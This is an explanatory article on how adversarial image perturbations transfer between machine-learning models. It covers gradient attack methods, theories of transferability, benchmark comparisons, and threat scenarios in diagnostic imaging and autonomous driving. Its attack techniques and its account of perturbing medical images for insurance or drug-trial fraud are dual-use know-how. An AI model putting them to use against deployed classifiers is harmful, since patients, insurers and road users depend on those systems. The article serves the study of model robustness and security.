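# Transfer of adversarial examples to medical image analysis and autonomous driving

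## Adversarial examples and attacks on models the attacker cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, while a person would still read the input correctly. Many adversarial examples built with one model also fool other models that the attacker has never seen, which researchers call transfer or transferability. Transfer is a practical concern for software that reads medical images and software that cars use to perceive the road, because companies in both fields usually keep their models private.

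Suppose a clinic uses a program to check photographs of patients' retinas for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program as the first AI system in medical imaging that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for marketing. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph, changing each pixel's brightness by a few levels. An eye doctor would see the same bleeding, but the program now reports a healthy eye. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gives a driving example, with two photographs of a stop sign that people cannot tell apart, the second of which a neural network labels a yield sign.

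The change that the attacker adds to an image is the perturbation, δ. Most image studies allow no pixel value to change by more than a set limit, ε (epsilon). An adversarial example for a model f and an image x with correct label y is then an image x + δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers tend to give ε as a fraction of 255. A limit of 16/255, common in work on transfer, lets each value change by up to about 6% of the full range.

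### Levels of access

The target model is the model the attacker wants to fool. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data. To build an adversarial example, the attacker needs only the target's weights, which can be used to compute how the output changes with each pixel. Few real attackers have these weights, but Vassilev and colleagues defend studying white-box attacks as a way to test models against the worst case.

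A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target model's internals. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target test inputs and learns from its answers. A product that returns a score for every possible label reveals more with each answer than one that returns only the top label, so the attacker needs fewer queries. A transfer attack uses no queries. The attacker obtains or trains a different model, called the surrogate, runs a white-box attack on it, and presents the resulting adversarial examples to the target. The taxonomy also includes gray-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box attacks. For instance, the attacker may know the target's architecture but not its weights, or have data much like its training data.

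Papernot and colleagues combined queries with transfer. They started with a small set of images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, had the target model label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. Then they shifted each image slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, had the target label the new images, and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. They made the adversarial examples using only the surrogate, but they needed to query the target to build it.

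Attackers often cannot query the models in cars and hospital software. A car's perception system does not return a label for every picture a stranger submits, and diagnostic software takes its images from the hospital's own scanners and sends its answers to clinicians. Someone who buys the car can experiment on it, but only slowly. If the model is an online service, a flood of strange inputs is easy to detect, as Papernot and colleagues point out. A transfer attack avoids these obstacles because it does not need to query the target. But without the target's answers, the attacker cannot check the perturbation before the real attempt or correct it afterwards.

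Adversarial images can fool commercial models that the attacker cannot see. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used public models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to build adversarial images, which they then submitted to the image-labelling company Clarifai. The images also fooled Clarifai's model, although the researchers did not know the model, its training data or its list of labels, and had not queried it to build a surrogate.

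### Two gradient methods

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the right answer. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do it in one step with the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

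The gradient ∇ₓL has one number for each pixel value, positive where raising the value would increase the loss and negative where lowering it would. The method uses only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, a perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts the total by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, which in one of their demonstrations corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, the total shifts by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size hardly changes the total, because its positive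 and negative effects cancel out. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method used a much larger ε of a quarter of the brightness range and produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established as the usual test of a model's robustness, takes many small ones:

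$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker starts at a random point within ε of the original image and moves each value by a small amount α. The attacker then clips any value more than ε from its original back to that limit, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats.

Taking more steps strengthens a white-box attack but does not always improve transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,000 images with ε at 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The one-step method fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of the images, while ten steps of 1.6/255, without the random start, fooled it on 99.6%. On VGG-16, a network of a different design, one step succeeded on 54.6% of the images and ten steps on only 36.5%, because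 the ten-step perturbation fits the surrogate too closely. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, raised the ten-step rate on VGG-16 to 57.9% without lowering the rate on ResNet-50.

### Goals, files and printed objects

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer, such as a speed-limit sign in place of a stop sign, and lowers the loss for that label. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made with existing single-surrogate methods almost never caused another model to give the chosen label, and they had to attack several surrogates at once to get targeted examples that transferred. Newer methods transfer better, but their results vary. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, one targeted attack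 succeeded on every image on its surrogate but on only 6.2% on VGG-16, while the best of the nine attacks in the same table reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. If a diagnostic model has only two answers, diseased or healthy, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because each image has only one wrong answer.

The attacker must also get the perturbation to the model. Papernot and colleagues altered an image file, and they concede that an attack on a real car would have to produce the same effect by changing the sign itself, perhaps with stickers or paint. A printed object can be as conspicuous as the attacker dares, so a limit of ε per pixel means little. But it covers only part of the scene, and it has to work despite changes in distance, viewing angle and light. Even experiments on files differ slightly from real use. Wang and colleagues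 note that several studies test perturbations with fractional pixel values that no ordinary image file can hold, and they recommend saving the altered image as a PNG or JPG before measuring anything.

### Measures of success

The attack success rate is, loosely, the share of attacked images on which the target errs, but researchers define it differently. Wang and colleagues divide the target's errors by the number of all altered images. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only the images that fooled the surrogate. Liu and colleagues used only images that all their models had classified correctly before the attack, and reported the share the target still classified correctly, so a low figure means strong transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also divides the transfer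 rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target, to account for targets that resist every attack.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models classify 1,000 images, and both misclassify the same 100 before any attack. After the attack, the surrogate misclassifies 500 images and the target 300, and 240 of these images are the same. The target had already misclassified 90 of its 300 before the attack. A white-box attack on the target would have produced 600 errors.

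| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, turned into an error rate | 210 / 900 | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Gu and colleagues | 240 / 500 | 48% |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, normalised rate | 30% / 60% | 50% |

Images that a model misclassifies without any attack can also distort a real table of results. Wang and colleagues include a target model made more robust by training on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Its error rate is 40.0% under the one-step attack, 39.7% under ten steps and 40.6% with momentum. Because the rate barely changes from one attack to another, most of these errors are probably mistakes the model would make without an attack.

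Transfer rates are best compared within a single study, and differing definitions are only part of the reason. Both Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues transferred examples from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 with a multi-step attack. The first group's figures imply that 79% of the images fooled VGG-16, compared with 36.5% for the second group's ten-step attack. But Liu and colleagues changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 23 levels out of 255 and used 100 images that every model had classified correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed no value to change by more than 16. Studies that name the same network may also use different weights, and newer published weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, likewise found unfair comparisons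 and too narrow a choice of surrogates and targets in the literature.

Studies of diagnostic models often report a different measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An attack can reduce the AUC below 0.5 by lowering the scores of diseased cases and raising those of healthy ones. At 0, the model ranks every healthy case above every diseased one. Unlike a success rate, the AUC does not depend on the threshold, the score at which the software raises an alarm. It can therefore fall substantially while few patients' results change, if most scores stay on the same side of the threshold.

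Success rates and AUC are model-level measures, calculated from one model's outputs on a set of images. An attack succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole product shows or does. A car films the same sign in many frames and may check it against a map, and a radiologist may look at the scan and overrule the software. Papernot and colleagues qualified their claim accordingly, writing that their altered stop sign might endanger "a car without failsafes".

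### Early history

Attacks on learned classifiers predate deep learning; Vassilev and colleagues trace them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported that they transfer between models. The researchers split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST into halves, trained networks on each, and built adversarial examples for a network from the first half. A network trained on the other half misread 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers increased the perturbation from a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that strength gave only 2.7%. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step method that made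 adversarial examples fast enough to produce in bulk. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues used transfer to attack remote services. They built examples on surrogate models trained by querying the targets, and these fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind 84.24% of the time, and models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), also examined transfer between different learning techniques. The hosted models were easier targets than those percentages suggest, because the services had trained them for the researchers' own accounts, on data that the researchers controlled. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes the same distinction between the Google service in that experiment, which customers train on their own data, and Google's Cloud Vision service, which Google trains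 on its own large collection before anyone outside can use it.

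## Why a perturbation built on one model fools another

A perturbation fitted to one network often affects another network trained for the same task more than random noise would, even though the two usually start from different random weights and may also differ in design and training data. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: the models' decision boundaries lie close together, their losses rise in similar directions, or they rely on the same patterns in the data, including patterns that people do not use.

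### How little agreement transfer needs

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one, also shows how transfer can work. Take an image with 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1, and suppose every weight in the surrogate and the target is either 0.001 or −0.001. The attacker changes each value by ε = 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255, adding where the surrogate's weight is positive and subtracting where it is negative. If all the target's weights had the same signs as the surrogate's, the target's score, which is the weighted sum of the values, would rise by 0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 3.01.

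Now suppose the signs agree on only 60% of the values. Those values push the target's score the way the attacker wants, and the other 40% push it back:

$$0.02 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \times (0.60 - 0.40) \approx 0.60$$

For random noise of the same size, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.02 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.008. The transferred perturbation therefore moves the score nearly 80 times as far as typical noise, although the models disagree on 40% of the values. With 51% agreement, the shift would still be 0.06, about eight times the noise, and with 50% it would be zero.

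A shift of 0.60 changes the target's answer only if the score was less than 0.60 from the threshold. If the distance was 0.5, the transfer attack succeeds with an ε of about 0.017, while a white-box attack on the target would need only about 0.003. Imperfect agreement still allows transfer in this model, but the attacker needs a perturbation five times as large.

### Nearby decision boundaries

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' boundaries. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on the MNIST digits. From each test image they moved in a straight line in one of three directions: towards the nearest image of a different digit, along an adversarial perturbation, or at random.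 They recorded the distance at which each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary. They found the same with models that detect malicious Android apps.

A perturbation that goes somewhat past the surrogate's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's too. When both models were neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. These distances are the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixels running from 0 to 1. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63, but the perturbations had a length of 5, enough to cross both boundaries. Perturbations of that length are not faint, since they change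 the 784 pixels of a digit by a root-mean-square average of about 18% of the brightness range.

The attacker also has many directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/α² perpendicular perturbations can each have at least a fraction α of the effect of the most damaging perturbation of the same length, as long as the image has that many values. In the linear example, the transferred perturbation has a fifth of the full effect, so there can be up to 25. In their experiments with two simple neural networks on MNIST, they found on average about 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. With convolutional networks, which most image software used at the time, the surrogate had about 15 such directions and only about two transferred,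 though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

Models of different designs put their boundaries in nearly the same place partly because of the data. In one experiment, the researchers took only images of 3s and 7s, computed the average image of each digit, and shifted every test image away from its own digit's average and towards the other's. They used no model to make this perturbation. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a neural network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Any model that separates the digits partly by the difference between their averages will be vulnerable to the same shift.

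Adversarial examples do not always transfer, even between two accurate models that are both vulnerable to them. With the original images of 3s and 7s, they transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two centre pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The linear model cannot use this difference, which depends on the product of the two pixels, but the quadratic model can and came to rely on it. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

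### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for how much damage a transferred perturbation does. They assume that the target's loss ℓ is roughly linear near the image. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \, \cos\theta$$

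where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The length of the target's gradient, ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂, measures how sensitive the target is to any attack. The cosine measures how much of a white-box attack's effect survives the transfer: all of it at 1 and none at 0. In the linear example, 60% agreement between the signs corresponds to a cosine of 0.2, which is why the score moved by a fifth of 3.01.

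The researchers tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others, without querying the target. The better the two models' gradients aligned, the closer the transfer attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Among models of the same type, smoother ones made better surrogates. The researchers smoothed them with regularisation, which penalises a model for fitting its training data too closely. A smooth surrogate's loss also changes less when it is retrained on a different sample, so the attack is less likely to exploit a quirk of one training run. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well.

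Large models fit the formula less well than these small ones. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet and found cosines close to zero for most images, although most of their untargeted adversarial images transferred. The linear example suggests a partial explanation. In that example, a perturbation ten times the white-box minimum will transfer if the cosine is 0.1, a value that is easy to dismiss as zero when an image has 150,528 values. Liu and colleagues could fool a surrogate with a root-mean-square change in pixel values of less than 2 levels out of 255, but those images transferred poorly. The images that transferred well had changes of about 23 levels.

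The formula also applies only near the original image, and a large perturbation moves the image outside that range. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of one network (VGG-16) and along a random direction, then mapped how each network labelled the results. The regions that the networks labelled correctly had nearly the same boundaries, even though the networks' gradients at the original photograph did not align. This is only one two-dimensional slice around one photograph, but it suggests that networks can have similar boundaries even when their local gradients differ. An attacker also cannot use the cosine to predict success, because computing it requires the target's gradient.

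### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and it is robust if that remains true after the worst perturbation the attacker may add:

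$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\,\right] > 0$$

A dog's ears might provide a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs could provide a useful but non-robust one, which a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training favors both kinds because both improve a model's accuracy. If two models learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both.

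To test whether such features exist, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each one faintly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the image with that wrong class, so a picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

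When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than guessing. A small part of its success may have come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. A stricter version of the experiment addresses this by giving every image of one class the same wrong label, so that all dogs are labelled as cats, for example. A network that relied on what people see would then misclassify real dogs. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs.

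To connect this to transfer, the researchers trained five network designs on the stricter mislabelled set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set. Five designs are a small sample, but one would expect this result if transfer depends on learning the same non-robust features.

Shared features do not account for every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images, a counterexample that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Some perturbations apparently exploit quirks of a single model, which is consistent with the feature explanation of transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes another part of the argument, the claim that non-robust features are alien to human perception.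 It argues that they rest on the same underlying patterns as robust features, and it uses this connection to build targeted examples that transfer well.

The three explanations are largely compatible. Models that learn the same features tend to have related gradients and nearby boundaries, and with the altered 3s and 7s, transfer failed when two models learned different features. But nobody can list the features that two large networks share, so an attacker cannot use the feature explanation to predict how often a perturbation will transfer between a given pair. Pre-training and training data influence which features a model learns, and experiments on medical models have tested how much they matter.

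### Making perturbations transfer better

An attack that takes many small steps can follow features of the surrogate's loss that no other model shares. In the map around the anemone fish image, Liu and colleagues found a small hole inside the region that VGG-16 labelled correctly. An image in that hole fools VGG-16 but none of the other four networks. A many-step attack can end up in such a hole, much as a model can overfit by memorising its training data. Most methods for raising transfer try to prevent this.

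Momentum does this by averaging over the attack's own path. At each step the attacker adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total of the earlier ones:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\|_1}$$

The attacker then changes each pixel value according to the sign of the accumulated gradient g. The number μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Directions that reverse from one step to the next mostly cancel out, while consistent ones build up. Later methods also average gradients from points around the current image, or search for a broad region of high loss instead of a narrow peak. If the target's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, a broad high-loss region on the surrogate will still overlap with one on the target.

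Input variation changes the image before each gradient calculation. The best-known method, usually called DIM, sometimes shrinks or enlarges the image by a random amount and pads it back to a fixed size. Other methods shift the image, scale its brightness, or shuffle and rotate blocks of it. Gu and colleagues write the general aim as maximising the expected loss over random transformations T:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_T\left[\,L\big(f(T(x+\delta)), y\big)\,\right] \quad \text{with no entry of } \delta \text{ larger than } \epsilon$$

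A perturbation that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place will fail on most of the transformed copies, so the attack has to find one that depends less on exact pixel positions.

The table adds these methods to Wang and colleagues' comparison of attacks built on ResNet-50. It gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
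|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
| Momentum and several resized copies per step (DEM) | 99.9 | 93.1 | 48.2 |
| Search for broad regions of high loss (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 |
| Transformed images and random perturbations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

Success on the surrogate is nearly perfect in every row, so it is almost useless for predicting how well an attack transfers. The plain ten-step attack almost never fooled the vision transformer, whose design differs most from ResNet-50's, but the strongest attack fooled it more often.

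An attacker can also look for a perturbation that fools several surrogates at once. The linear example shows why this helps. Suppose three surrogates each match the target's signs on 60% of the values, and their mistakes are independent. If the attacker uses the majority sign at each value, 64.8% of the signs match the target's, and the score moves by 0.89 instead of 0.60. With five such surrogates, it would move by 1.10. If the surrogates all made the same mistakes, the shift would stay at 0.60 however many there were, so variety matters more than number.

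Liu and colleagues tested ensembles by attacking four of their five networks together and trying the images on the fifth. In untargeted attacks, the fifth network classified at most 6% of the images correctly, compared with 5% to 39% for images made with a single surrogate. The ensemble perturbations were also smaller, at about 17 levels instead of 23. The gain was greater for targeted attacks. Single-surrogate images made another network give the chosen label at most 4% of the time, whereas ensemble images succeeded 11% to 46% of the time, depending on the held-out network. The targeted ensemble perturbations were larger, at about 30 levels, but increasing the size had not helped the single-surrogate attacks.

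The maps around the anemone fish help explain why targeted attacks need this. The boundary of the correct label's region was nearly the same for all the networks, but far from the original photograph they assigned different wrong labels. Each network produced at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the slice, so following a single gradient will usually not lead an attacker to one particular label.

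### Which methods really are better

Dozens of papers claim to improve on earlier transfer attacks, often after comparing a new method with weak competitors. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred of these attacks under a common set-up. Some newer gradient methods did worse than an older one that averages gradients around the image. The older method averaged 52.7% across 13 models, while two later ones, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached 36.3% and 39.9%. The 13 models include five defended models and the surrogate itself, whose inclusion raises every average. The researchers also criticise papers that compare a new input-variation method only with gradient methods, since input variation generally transfers better.

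*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 attacks and found that DIM, one of the earliest input-variation methods, outperformed all later methods of that kind once every method had fair settings. It also found that transfer attacks could get past a leading defence that purifies images before classification.

Much of the apparent progress since DIM may come from using extra copies of the image rather than better transformations. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 table, DIM averages 49.6%, and 13 of the 18 other input-variation methods do better, which seems to contradict the claim about DIM. But the table mixes methods that transform the image once per step with methods that average the gradients of many transformed copies, which takes more computation. DEM applies DIM's random resizing to several copies and averages 68.1%, higher than nine of the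 other methods. Extra copies cannot explain all of the progress, because seven methods still beat DEM, and OPS averages 91.2%.

### Tests on online services

Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai in 2016 with 400 adversarial images made from 100 photographs. Most of the untargeted images fooled the service. Of the targeted images, 57% of those made with VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made with an ensemble of four networks received labels unrelated to the photograph. Far fewer received labels close to the target, 2% and 18% respectively. For example, a picture of rose hips whose target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, received labels including "Buddha" and "temple". Clarifai used its own list of labels, so the researchers had to judge whether an answer was wrong or close to the target. The targeted ensemble images also had large perturbations of about 30 levels, nearly 12% of the brightness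 range.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) ran a much larger test, with 180 settings on four commercial cloud platforms, and found that transfer was poor on average, a less alarming result. The one-step gradient method gave stable results in object classification, which fits the evidence that attacks with more steps can overfit the surrogate. Simpler surrogates did not necessarily work better, contrary to what Demontis and colleagues had found with small models.

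The laboratory comparisons probably overstate how well attacks transfer to an unknown commercial model. In those tests, the surrogates and the undefended targets had usually learned from the same ImageNet photographs and used the same 1,000 labels. If transfer depends on shared features, these conditions favour it. An attacker's surrogate has less in common with a model that a company trained on its own images and labels. But the cloud tests predate the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark, so newer methods could exceed their low average.

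## Medical fraud, access to hospital images and what radiologists notice

To use transfer against diagnostic software, an attacker needs a motive and a way to get the altered image into the software. In many hospitals, a radiologist will also look at that image.

### Attacks on eye, chest and skin classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. One checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist, one checked chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and one checked close-up photographs of moles for melanoma. The researchers started each classifier from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet to label everyday photographs, then trained it further on a public collection of medical images.

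They attacked the classifiers in two ways. The first was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and an ε of 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The second was a conspicuous patch that covers part of the image. They optimised the patch over the whole training set, with random positions, sizes and angles, so that the same patch would work on any image (a universal perturbation). For comparison, they made patches from real images that the classifier had assigned to the desired class with the most confidence.

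For the transfer attacks, the researchers built the adversarial examples on a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target. The table gives the target's accuracy, with AUC in brackets.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Faint perturbation, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
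| Faint perturbation, transfer | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Patch, transfer | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

On retinal photographs, the faint perturbation worked almost as well when transferred from another model as it did with full access to the target. On skin images, the target model was still right 37.9% of the time, although its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell to 0.071. Patches made from real images did far less damage than optimised ones, so covering part of the image does not explain the damage from the optimised patches.

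As in the laboratory comparisons on ImageNet, the set-up favoured transfer. The surrogate and the target had the same architecture and pre-training, and evidently the same medical training data, since the researchers name only one training set for each task. An outsider would rarely have a company's training images.

Guessing the architecture may be easier. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all the most successful published systems for medical images start from one of a few ImageNet models, and they expect developers to disclose their designs for peer review. Medical images also vary less than road scenes because technicians use standard positions and exposures. A perturbation therefore does not have to work despite the changes in angle and light that affect a road sign.

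### Billing and drug trials as motives

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the most likely attackers are people who already work in health care. In the United States, a doctor or hospital sends the insurer codes for a patient's diagnosis and treatment, and the payment often depends on them. Some providers upcode, or bill for a more expensive service than they performed. The researchers cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011.

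Their main example is a dermatologist who is paid for each mole removed. To prevent unnecessary operations, an insurer could refuse to pay unless a melanoma classifier confirms the diagnosis. The dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles until the classifier calls them malignant. In a real case of unnecessary surgery, a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

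Drug companies could have a similar motive. Cancer trials often use the size of tumours on scans to judge whether a drug works. If a regulator required a model to measure the tumours, a company could perturb the scans so that the model reports a better result. One study that the researchers cite put the median revenue of a new cancer drug at $1.67 billion in the four years after approval. Similarly, if insurers had to cover eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, they could perturb photographs of mild cases so that the model classifies them as healthy.

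A year later, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019, in *Science*) focused less on images and more on billing codes, which insurers were already checking with machine learning. In one example, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the claim, and to bill instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim can be accurate, but the doctor has still chosen the codes to get the claim accepted.

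The billing examples show that providers adapt what they submit to an insurer's rules, but not that anyone would perturb an image. Perturbing an image would make sense only if an insurer or regulator used an image classifier to approve claims or drugs. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) conceded that he could not find an insurer or regulator that did. He did not consider attacks on imaging systems very realistic at the time, but he expected this to change as regulators approved more image software.

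If insurers do adopt such classifiers, a fraudulent doctor would have some advantages over other attackers. The doctor is supposed to submit the images, so would not need to break into any system. A failed attempt may lead only to a rejected claim, so even an unreliable attack could be profitable. The insurer also responds to every claim, so a practice that submits hundreds could slowly learn what works, which turns a pure transfer attack into something closer to a query attack. However, the 2018 accuracies do not measure how often this particular fraud would succeed, because they combine harmless moles misclassified as malignant with melanomas misclassified as harmless, and the dermatologist needs only the first kind of error.

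Harming patients is a less plausible motive. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson dismissed the idea of a malicious doctor manipulating cancer diagnoses, saying, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person." His FAQ compares this to hacking pacemakers, which researchers had known how to do for more than a decade but few people seemed motivated to do.

### Simpler ways to cheat

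Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers seldom need a faint perturbation. They looked for a real product that someone would want to attack using input indistinguishable from the original, and where nothing less subtle would work, but did not find a compelling case. People who illegally stream boxing matches try to evade video-recognition software by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers who send advertisements as images make the whole image from scratch.

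The same researchers apply this to the altered stop sign, perhaps the most common example in the literature. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle perturbation may not transfer to the car's model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even without an attack.

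*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar view of machine-learning security in general. In medicine, it would be simpler to swap the file. The dermatologist could send the insurer a photograph of another patient's melanoma, which any good classifier would call malignant. This requires neither a surrogate model nor transfer.

Finlayson and colleagues anticipated the objection that a fraudster could simply submit another patient's image. Retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its records for the same image under another name. Either check could expose a swapped file, but a faint perturbation leaves the identifying features in place. A human auditor may not help much, because specialists often disagree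 about borderline cases and a dermatologist who perturbs only those images can defend the diagnosis. The 2019 article describes a likely escalation in which fraudsters first send images of other patients' moles, insurers start checking identities, and the fraudsters move on to perturbations.

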